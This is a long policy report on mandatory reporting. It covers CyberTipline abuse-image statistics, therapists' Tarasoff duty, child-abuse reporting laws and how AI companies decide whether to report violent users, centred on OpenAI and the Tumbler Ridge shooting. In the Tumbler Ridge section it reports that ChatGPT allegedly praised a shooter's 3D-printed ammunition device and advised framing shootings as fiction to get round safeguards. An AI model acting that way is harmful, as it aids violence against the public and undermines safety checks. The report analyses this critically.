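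In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI", but none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated pictures. The company had been scanning material from the public web before using it to train its models, and its software compared each file with a database of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes part of the confusion to the reporting form. It had one "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for a picture that a model had made, for a user's attempt to make one, or for an old picture in training data.

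Police could not act on these reports. None of the 1.1 million contained information about a suspect or a location, and NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon hadn't attached the files. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the reports "inactionable" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon replied that it didn't have the missing details because of how it had sourced the data.

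Nearly all of the reports were also wrong. The comparison relies on hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. Some hashes stay almost the same when somebody crops or compresses a picture, and the company chooses how close two codes must be to count as a match. Amazon had chosen a loose setting to avoid missing anything. When its staff later looked at the 1,098,047 files it had reported, they confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that it had retracted those. Without them, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would be about 20.2 million, slightly below 2024.

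By the threshold formula, a company that accepts a hit rate of 0.4% is treating a missed image as about 250 times as bad as a false report. Amazon probably never made that calculation. It knew that its setting produced many false positives, but a false report did it almost no harm, while an abuse image left in the training data of a commercial model would have caused a scandal. Amazon could still have deleted every loose match and reported only those that a person had confirmed.

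The false positives did less harm than one would expect from their number, because the pictures came from web pages and Amazon had no customer to accuse. They wasted NCMEC's time and misled lawmakers and the public about the problem for about six months. NCMEC learned of them only in January 2026, though Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board.

### How certain are the AI companies' reports?

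OpenAI sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That was 69% more than the 75,027 reports it sent in the same period a year earlier. OpenAI doesn't break the total down by how it found the material, so it is hard to judge how certain the company was about what it reported.

Anthropic does. It sent 15,079 reports in the same period, and Anthropic (2026) divides most of them into three groups.

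| How Anthropic found it | Reports | Is the material illegal? | What a correct report may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 | Nearly certain, if the match is strict | Somebody who has a copy of an old image |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | Less certain | A child whom nobody has identified |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk | 193 | Depends on reading the conversation | Abuse that is planned or under way |

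The three groups leave 254 reports unexplained.

A match is strong evidence because people have already reviewed the picture. NCMEC's analysts examine an image at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But the software can still match the wrong picture, as happened at Amazon, and a correct match doesn't establish why the user had it. Some people share a shocking picture out of outrage, and NCMEC treats widely copied viral images as less urgent.

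A classifier estimates from patterns whether a picture that nobody has catalogued shows abuse, so it has no earlier judgement to rely on. It can wrongly flag a picture of an adult who looks young or a child in the bath. But reports of uncatalogued pictures are the most likely to lead police to a child who is still in danger. A company that cared only about the share of its reports that are correct would switch the classifier off and lose these reports.

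The 193 reports in the third group are the most like reports of violent threats, because someone has to judge a person's intentions from a conversation. They make up just over 1% of Anthropic's total.

The companies' totals are hard to compare. xAI sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and had already sent 127,000 in 2026 when it answered Senator Grassley, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. NCMEC at first judged more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports unusable because they contained so little information about the user. After NCMEC escalated the matter to X Corp., xAI resent all of them with the missing details. Across the industry, excluding Amazon, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 133,000 AI-related reports from 2025 that didn't explain how AI was involved.

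### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before an emergency video appointment, and the doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Kashmir Hill reported the story in the New York Times in 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers. A classifier flagged them as possible new abuse material, and a human reviewer didn't overrule it. Google closed his account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, because Google was also his phone company. Google reported him to the CyberTipline, and the San Francisco police got warrants for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history.

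The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's email address and phone number no longer worked, so Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. Mark sent Google the police's conclusion and asked for his account back, and Google refused. Hill found another father, in Houston, with almost the same story.

Human review didn't help here because the pictures didn't include the message from a doctor's office that settled the case. Google could have asked Mark for an explanation before reporting him, though asking a real abuser would give him time to destroy evidence. Once the police had cleared Mark, that concern was no longer a reason to keep his account closed. Section 2258B gave Google immunity for the report, while restoring the account would have exposed the company to some risk, however small, for the benefit of one customer.

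### What police do with the reports

The Stanford Internet Observatory published the most thorough study of the CyberTipline in April 2024, after interviewing 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere. It found that officers had far more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which ones mattered. Two reports might look identical, though only one would lead to a man who was abusing a child. Interviewees estimated that about 5% to 8% of American reports end in an arrest. The researchers blamed incomplete reports from platforms, outdated technology at NCMEC and the need for warrants to open files that no platform employee had viewed.

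Some of this has improved. The REPORT Act makes companies keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, so police who get to a report late can still get the evidence. It also lets NCMEC use cloud storage. Since January 2026, police have been able to send seized images electronically instead of mailing hard drives.

The workload is still heavy. About 1.9 million of the 2025 reports were each linked to a U.S. state. If those reports were divided evenly among the country's 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, each task force would receive about 85 a day.

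European police forces have published figures on how many of the reports they receive concern a crime:

- Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged about 48% of them not criminal under German law.
- Ireland's police received 4,192 in 2020. They confirmed about 20% as abuse material and about 11% as false positives. The rest fell in between, for instance because there was too little information.
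- The Swiss federal police have put the share with no criminal relevance at about 80%.

The same Irish figures could support a claim that 80% of the reports were useless or that only 11% were wrong. National laws also differ, so a picture that an American company must report may be legal elsewhere. The German figure also means that police received more than 100,000 reports of apparent crimes in a year, and the share of reports that described apparent crimes was far higher than a chatbot company could expect when reporting threats of violence.

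At a New Mexico trial in March 2026, state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal law for the over-reporting (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

The law partly explains the excess reports, since it penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake. However, Meta also reported violent pictures that had nothing to do with children, which no law required, because of a fault in how its software bundled files. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC agreed on a separate label for less serious sexual messages, so that NCMEC could keep them out of the task forces' queues. NCMEC's software still sent them there until January 2026. According to Meta, fixing this cut its reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports of abuse images.

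In April 2026 Grassley wrote to eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports, and published NCMEC's assessment of each. TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation and had told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities. Grindr included location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025. By August NCMEC said that all eight had "significantly" improved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and Grindr promised to resend about 54,000 old reports with locations.

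The senator had good reason to advertise his success, and NCMEC had good reason to thank him for it. But the companies made these changes within months and without any new law, which suggests that they could have sent better reports all along. They had faced no consequences for bad reports until a Senate chairman sent them a public letter.

A company that improves its reports may also send fewer of them. Snap cut its total from 1.174 million in 2024 to about 752,000 in 2025, and says that one task force now finds about half of its reports usable, compared with perhaps one in five a few years ago. If the newer rate held for all of Snap's 2025 reports and the older one for its 2024 reports, the number of usable reports would have risen from about 235,000 to 376,000. But the rates are one task force's impression, relayed by Snap. NCMEC says that when police gave feedback on Snapchat's 2025 reports,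 they found more than 80% unusable.

### The children the system finds

Supporters of the system reply that it rescues children, and that this justifies even a large number of useless reports. In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 800 enticement reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. NCMEC also began tracking over 11,000 new cases of exploitation from images and referred more than 9,400 cases to police to identify the victim.

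Britain's National Crime Agency has said that work based largely on companies' reports leads to about 800 arrests a month and protects about 1,200 children. NCMEC attributed roughly 179,000 reports to the United Kingdom in 2023, so the arrests equal about 5% of reports, close to the American estimates. Although 5% is a poor hit rate for a detector, it is impressive for a public service if the other 95% of reports can be dismissed quickly and without harming anyone.

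Some of the larger numbers are easy to misread. Shehan told the Senate that police have identified more than 36,000 children in abuse images with NCMEC's help, but that total goes back to 2002, and many of the images came from computers that police had seized, not from companies' reports. NCMEC also said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. According to Hill, that figure included the sons of both fathers whom Google had reported.

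Individual cases show the value of the reports more clearly. In February 2026 the CyberTipline received a report with pictures of the sexual abuse of an infant boy. NCMEC's analysts saw that the pictures were new and used data stored in the files to find a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of getting the referral, state investigators had identified the baby and arrested a suspect.

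## What happened when therapists and others were made to warn or report?

Therapists had to judge from conversation whether someone would commit violence long before chatbot companies did. Since the 1970s, most American states have let a victim's family sue a therapist who knew that a patient was dangerous and did nothing. Some lawyers now want courts to treat chatbot companies the same way.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

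In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his psychologist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, who had turned him down. The clinicians decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing, as Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. The officers thought Poddar was rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The clinic's head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody told Tarasoff, who was in Brazil, or her parents. Poddar stopped therapy and killed her that October, after she came home.

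American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent somebody else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. When Tarasoff's parents sued, the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between therapist and patient. In 1974 it held that therapists could have a duty to warn the intended victim. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced the duty to warn with a broader one. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the victim, telling the police and having the patient confined are all ways of doing so.

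The court found that the police had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and so owed her no legal duty. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the clinicians had been careless.

The Tarasoff case is an odd basis for a duty to report, because the clinicians did report Poddar to the police. The police misjudged him, and a warning to Tarasoff might have saved her.

Two of the judges raised objections that people now make about chatbots. Justice Mosk agreed that a therapist who had predicted violence should act on it, but he opposed extending the duty to therapists who only "should" have predicted it, because he doubted that psychiatrists could predict violence reliably. Justice Clark argued in dissent that dangerous patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, so the duty would cause more violence than it prevented.

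The duty later narrowed. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if the county released him, and he did so within a day of his release. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child. A 1985 statute then limited California therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

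### What the states require now

Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 with a permissive rule and four with neither. Under a permissive rule, a therapist may break confidentiality to prevent violence but doesn't have to. Both kinds of rule lower F (the cost of a false report), and a mandatory duty also raises M (the cost of a missed threat).

California changed its statute again in 2013. According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), therapists now have a duty only to protect, and don't have to warn anybody. But a therapist who warns both the victim and the police gets immunity from lawsuits. One who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can choose something else, such as more frequent sessions or a change of medication, and is liable only if that choice was negligent. Therapists who fear being sued still have a reason to call the police,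 because only warning both the victim and the police brings certain immunity.

Lawsuits seem to be rare. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) analysed 70 Tarasoff-related cases from 1985 to 2006, about three a year nationwide. The search would have missed many claims that settled early, but the number still suggests M is low for the average therapist. Any large effect of the rule on therapists' behaviour would have to come mostly from fear, or from professional training that presents the duty as strict.

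### Did the duty to warn cause more killings?

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Justice Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their rules in different years, so Edwards could compare how homicide rates moved in states that changed their rules with how they moved over the same period in states that did not. Edwards estimated that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people. If that is right, the duty has caused many more deaths than it has prevented.

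Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), an earlier version of the study, used death certificates from 1981 to 2003. It controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year and each state's own trend, as well as unemployment, police spending, other crime, suicide, drugs and state politics. The estimated effect was larger, at about 10% to 12%, for killings by people who were not strangers to the victim. That fits the theory, because patients are more likely to talk about killing someone they know.

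Edwards offers three explanations. Patients who know about the duty may say less about violence, so therapists can't treat it. Some people may avoid therapy, and therapists may turn away risky patients to avoid being sued. In surveys Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 and 60% in 1993 noticed that patients were more reluctant to discuss violent or sensitive matters. He warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted to get rid of the duty. The study has no data on who sought treatment or what they told their therapists, so it can't show which explanation, if any, is right.

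There are several reasons to doubt the 5% figure:

- **Its size.** Edwards cites an estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of British homicides. If the American share is similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean that the duty increased killings by this group by half. Edwards replies that the affected group is larger, because it includes people whom the duty kept out of therapy.
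- **Timing.** By the dissertation's count, 16 of the 28 states with a firm mandatory duty adopted it between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in some states much more than in others. Edwards controlled for crack with drug deaths and federal cocaine arrests, which are rough measures. California's own change came too early for his data.
- **A result in the wrong direction.** In four states, courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty when the right case came along. Killings by non-strangers there were about 16% to 18% *lower* than the model would otherwise predict.
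- **The comparison with permissive rules.** Edwards found no effect from permissive rules, but that estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a 10% fall to an 11% rise. The study therefore can't show that permissive rules are safer than mandatory ones, although Edwards recommends switching to them.
- **A weak check.** The duty shouldn't affect manslaughter, which people don't plan, so Edwards tested whether it appeared to. One of the dissertation's two manslaughter tables repeats the homicide figures almost exactly, which looks like a copying mistake. The estimates in the other are too imprecise to rule out a 5% effect.

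Econometricians have since found that this kind of design can be biased. When states adopt a law at different times, the standard method partly compares late adopters with states that already have the law. This can badly bias the result if the law's effect grows over time, as some of Edwards's estimates suggest. A new analysis with current methods would be more useful than further debate about the old one.

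The closest follow-up, *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018), concerns a different duty. It compared states that hold psychiatrists liable for patients' suicides with states that don't, and suggests that wider liability may have increased suicide. The result is in the same direction as the earlier study's, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since Edwards worked on both.

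Justice Clark's prediction is plausible but unproven. The safest conclusion from Edwards is that nobody has shown that a mandatory duty reduces killings, although many states have had one for about forty years.

### What mandatory reporting of child abuse found

Many countries require doctors, teachers and others to report suspected child abuse. In the United States, the law usually penalizes people who fail to report and gives immunity to those who report in good faith, as it does for online platforms and child abuse images.

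The clearest evidence of what such a duty changes comes from Western Australia, which began in January 2009 to require doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) compared the yearly averages for these professions before and after the change.

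| | Before the law | After the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 | 912 |
| Confirmed cases | 160 | 327 | 167 |

The number of children whom the authorities identified as abused doubled under the law, although the share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24% to 13%. Professionals had evidently been holding back reports worth making, so the lower share does not by itself show that the law harmed the system.

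The extra reports are the best guide to whether the duty went too far. About 9% of them led to a confirmed case, so the law brought roughly ten unconfirmed reports for each additional child found. Most people would probably accept that ratio, particularly since investigators may have lacked proof for some reports that were true. The authorities investigated a smaller share of reports at first, but the share then recovered, so they seem to have needed about two years to catch up. The study has no comparison state, and publicity or training may explain some of the rise.

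Extending the duty to the whole population seems to achieve less. About 18 American states oblige every adult to report suspected abuse, and the rest oblige only certain professions. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups using national records for 2013. It found no higher rate of confirmed physical abuse in the states with the universal duty, and reports there were less likely to be confirmed. States define and confirm abuse differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a duty plausibly works better on teachers and nurses, who see many children and know what ordinary injuries look like, than on neighbours who hear shouting through a wall.

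### The argument over AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Lawfare that courts should recognise a narrow version of the Tarasoff duty for AI companies. She gives two main reasons. First, AI companies sometimes have special knowledge of a danger, as therapists do, and disclosing it should be easier for them because they owe users much less confidentiality. Second, the duty would let courts ask the familiar question of whether a company acted reasonably on what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective "product".

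Her example is Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father, in a lawsuit, calls a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that no one restricted it. Her proposal would therefore also cover self-harm, though companies might notify an emergency contact chosen by the user instead of the police.

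A second article by Lior, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, states the limit on the duty most clearly. The duty would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, so companies would not be liable for the enormous number of conversations that nobody has read.

A company could avoid this duty, like others that depend on what it knows, by not finding out about threats, for instance by letting software ban users without human review. Cheon and colleagues found that of the six AI companies they studied, only OpenAI publicly says that people decide whether to refer a user to the police. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, and a "should have known" standard like the one in the 1976 ruling would allow them to. But under that standard, courts would again be judging with hindsight what the company should have known.

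On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and denied that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It had already argued that the suits belong in British Columbia, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. A Californian precedent would not bind judges there.

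Diab, a Canadian law professor, opposes any law that would force companies to report. He argues that doctors who report child abuse and banks that report suspicious payments are detecting a possible crime, while a chatbot company has to predict one from fragments of text. He also expects that companies forced to report would do so to protect themselves, leaving the police to find the missing context. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with police and mental-health experts. Van Dort supports a mandatory law but wants experts to screen the cases first, so that police hear only about the ones that need police attention.

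Diab also considers having companies report to an independent agency of threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence centre. He thinks this would reduce over-reporting but would still depend on companies scanning everybody's conversations.

New York's experience suggests that officials who review therapists' reports may also have little to gain from rejecting them. Since 2013 the state has required mental-health professionals to report patients who are likely to cause serious harm. County officials review the reports and pass names to the state, which checks them against gun licences. By October 2014 the list had about 34,500 names, and the New York Times found that fewer than 300 of those people had a gun permit. One county's commissioner told the paper that he had at first scrutinised every report, but later approved some without reading the details.

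### How close is the analogy?

A therapist usually knows a patient's name, history and family, and can ask whether there is a gun in the house. A chatbot company may have only an email address, but it may also have far more of the person's own words. Darren Zhou wrote to ChatGPT for two months, and few therapists hear a patient rehearse a killing in such detail. The company's main disadvantage is that it can't easily check what a person writes.

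Reviewers at AI companies are generally not clinicians, but clinical training helps less in predicting violence than one might expect. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed psychiatric emergency patients for six months. They found that 53% of the patients whom clinicians had thought likely to be violent became violent, compared with 36% of similar patients who had not caused concern. The clinicians did only slightly better than chance, and they were predicting any violence rather than murder. The case for expert reviewers therefore rests more on their ability to recognise fiction, fantasy and illness than on their ability to foresee attacks.

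The biggest difference between therapists and chatbot companies is probably that therapists have a continuing relationship with their patients. California's duty to protect is more flexible than a duty to warn because a therapist can meet it by seeing the patient more often, adjusting the treatment or arranging a hospital bed. A chatbot company can direct the user to a helpline, close the account or call the police. If courts gave chatbot companies a duty to protect, a cautious one would probably treat it as a duty to report.

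The same difference makes Edwards's study a weaker guide to chatbots. If the duty did increase killings, it presumably did so by driving people away from treatment that would have calmed them. Nobody knows whether talking to a chatbot makes violent people less dangerous. If it doesn't, users who stop confiding in one lose no treatment, though the police lose a warning.

If one therapy patient in 1,000 were planning an attack, and a therapist recognised 90% of these patients and wrongly suspected 1% of the rest, about 8% of the therapist's suspicions would be right. Among users of the imaginary chatbot, one in 10 million is planning an attack. If someone judged them all with the same accuracy, only about one in 111,000 of their suspicions would be right.

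But Lior's duty wouldn't apply to every user. About one in 1,100 of the users flagged by the chatbot's software was planning an attack, nearly the same proportion as among the therapist's patients, so a human reviewer would start from roughly the same odds as the therapist. That answers much of the objection about numbers. The company would still have far more cases to assess, with 120,000 flags compared with the therapist's few dozen patients, and a mistaken policy would affect thousands of people at once. But a regulator could compare thousands of the company's decisions and correct the policy, which is nearly impossible with judgements that therapists make one at a time in private.

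## How have AI companies decided which threats to report?

Some lawyers want AI companies to have a duty like the one therapists have, which would begin once people at the company had reviewed a flagged conversation. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI did this about eight months before the shooting. The company's decision not to report has a fuller public record than any other such decision by a chatbot company.

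### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case went to human reviewers, who, according to O'Leary, had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated calling the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not report it.

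British Columbia's lawsuit goes further, alleging that the reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's leaders refused. If so, the reviewers who read the chats had a lower threshold for reporting than the leaders responsible for the company's costs. No court has tested the allegation.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. Mother Jones has since published parts of her conversations, which The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises. ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. Novelists are among the harmless users reviewers most want to avoid reporting, so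 an attacker who poses as one is hard to catch.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

A report might not have prevented the attack. Local police already knew of her worrying behaviour, and officers had been to the home on mental-health calls and had once seized guns there. They might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it. But police knew about the household and the guns, OpenAI had her words, and the two together might have looked more serious than either did alone. In October 2026 American authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with her to plan the attack, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. If the charge is true, questioning her might also have led police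 to him.

In the invented example used earlier, if police could stop only one attack in five, the harm caused by missing a threat would fall from 1,000 to 200, and society's threshold for reporting would rise from about 1% to about 5%. The cases that the chatbot's reviewers passed on were real 7.5% of the time, so it would still have been right to report them.

### Target, means and timing

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", and that it had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. In practice, OpenAI must have relied heavily on those three details under the old criteria.

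A checklist like that is easy to apply and to defend afterwards, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. If half of attackers mentioned a target, half a weapon and half a date, independently of one another, only one in eight would mention all three. A company that required all three would not report the other seven, however alarming their conversations were. But an angry customer who typed a bomb threat with an address and a time would meet all three requirements, even with no plan to carry it out.

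Many more harmless people write about violence without a target or a date than with both, so the looser test, which doesn't require those details, will also lead reviewers to send police more false reports. OpenAI hasn't published how many more.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to police if it discovered it today. The company said this 16 days after the killings, to a minister who was demanding action, and outsiders cannot check it. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts on the criteria "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If staff had then reviewed the accounts they had banned for violence under the old criteria, they might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary mentions no such review, which would have taken fairly little work because reviewers had already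 identified those accounts.

The timing may also hurt OpenAI in court. American federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from fixing problems. The rule doesn't protect improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in, say, November 2025, the families' lawyers could probably tell a jury that the company had recognised the fault in its test but left its earlier decisions unchanged.

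O'Leary also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, referrals to local helplines, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. That sensitivity could matter as much as the referral criteria, because reviewers never see conversations that the systems don't flag.

### Ministers, an apology and 38 lawsuits

Four Canadian ministers had met OpenAI two days before the letter. That spring Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted police to the banned account. The company published its review procedure on 28 April. The next day the family of the murdered educational assistant sued it in a federal court in California, one of seven families that sued the company that month.

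British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI then walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs, including survivors of the shooting, sued at the start of September (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September, in what Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court.

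The province wants to recover the public cost of policing, health care, counselling, demolishing the school and building a new one, without giving a figure. British Columbia passed a law specifically for each of its suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but here it relies on Californian common law, starting with the Tarasoff ruling on therapists. Its eight claims are the same as the first eight in the complaint by the educational assistant's family. Five of them would give companies quite different incentives. The last column of the table is an inference about those incentives, not part of the complaint.

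| Claim | What the province alleges | What a win would encourage companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn police | Reviewers recommended a report and leaders refused | Report whenever a reviewer recommends it, or stop asking reviewers for recommendations |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had removed for violent misuse | Look harder for banned users who return |
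| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept serving the user although it knew of the danger | Cut users off sooner, or avoid knowing |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI promised publicly to detect and refer threats, then did it carelessly | Promise less |
| Design defect | ChatGPT was built to validate users and keep them engaged, and did not refuse reliably | Change how the chatbot answers |

The undertaking claim is a problem for anyone who wants companies to be open about their thresholds. A company that publishes a detailed promise to refer dangerous users gives plaintiffs something to hold it to, so if the claim succeeded, company lawyers would have a good reason to keep the criteria vague.

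Each claim has a weak point. The province has to show that a therapist's duty extends to a chatbot company, and that a chatbot can be "entrusted" to a dangerous person as a car or a gun can. The aiding and abetting claim requires actual knowledge and intent. The police's earlier contact with the attacker will help OpenAI argue that a report would have made no difference.

OpenAI at first mainly argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits, Weichel reports, and in December it also denied owing the special duty that therapists owe.

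No court has ruled on any of these claims, but on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, apart from passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for sealing them, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

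That finding came in a dispute over sealing documents, in which OpenAI had to prove its case, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers chatbots. But it makes relying on the Act's complete defence for good-faith reports riskier for companies.

Another case concerns warning the victim. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman known as Doe sued in a state court in San Francisco and named Altman personally as a defendant. A court found her stalker incompetent to stand trial, and a procedural mistake then led to his release. According to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*, he has threatened her since, and she wants his ChatGPT transcripts to protect herself. OpenAI suspended his accounts but has not met her other requests.

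If the Stored Communications Act applies, OpenAI has an excuse for not warning the person in danger, because the Act's emergency exception lets a provider give messages only to a government body. But sending the chats only to police could repeat the failure in the Tarasoff case, where officers were warned but nobody told the victim.

### Anthropic and the Florida sheriff

Seven months after Tumbler Ridge, Anthropic reported Carli Heller, who had written to Claude that she would "shoot up" her local sheriff's office. Wilkins thinks the company was trying to avoid a similar disaster, but Anthropic hasn't commented, so its motive is a guess. Her messages would have come close to meeting even OpenAI's old test, since she had named a target, wrote the next day that she had a new gun, and left out only the date. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic's threshold is lower than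 OpenAI's was.

Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A private diary wouldn't count, but a chat that the company's staff can read arguably does, so the monitoring that exposed the threat may also have made it a crime. If a court agrees, the report will have uncovered a crime whether or not she would ever have hurt anybody. Reports of child abuse images work the same way, since the images themselves are illegal. Threat reports in Florida would then look more accurate than identical reports in a place without such a law.

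Constantin reports that Sheriff Carmine Marceno said his office has to take such threats seriously and that users are "never truly anonymous". Civil liberties lawyers tend to worry about the monitoring that comes before the report. Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", but she also found it hard to dismiss the concern that AI could help people commit mass killings. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current models can't reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from a dangerous one, and that a low threshold could flag a writer working on a murder story.

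### When the company is the target

Most of Anthropic's known reports concern threats against Anthropic. Police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard show that the company reported threats against its executives and employees to the city's police at least nine times in 2026. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises the reports. In five of the nine cases, the person had made the threat to Claude or in a customer-support chat, and Anthropic gave police details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses.

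In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund and unable to reach a human, wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and told police that he believed the threat, though he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man, who still uses Claude, told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". Anthropic reported him without banning him, whereas OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar without alerting police.

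On 29 July a user told Claude that they were taking 20 pounds of plastic explosive to the San Francisco office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day, after the threatened time had passed. The analyst who spoke to officers didn't find the threat credible, because no attack had happened, and said that the offices were closed that week. The user had named a target, a means and a time, which met every criterion on OpenAI's old checklist, but apparently posed no danger.

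The August case went much the same way. A user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". The employee who spoke to police said he wasn't worried for his own safety but that the company wanted the incident documented.

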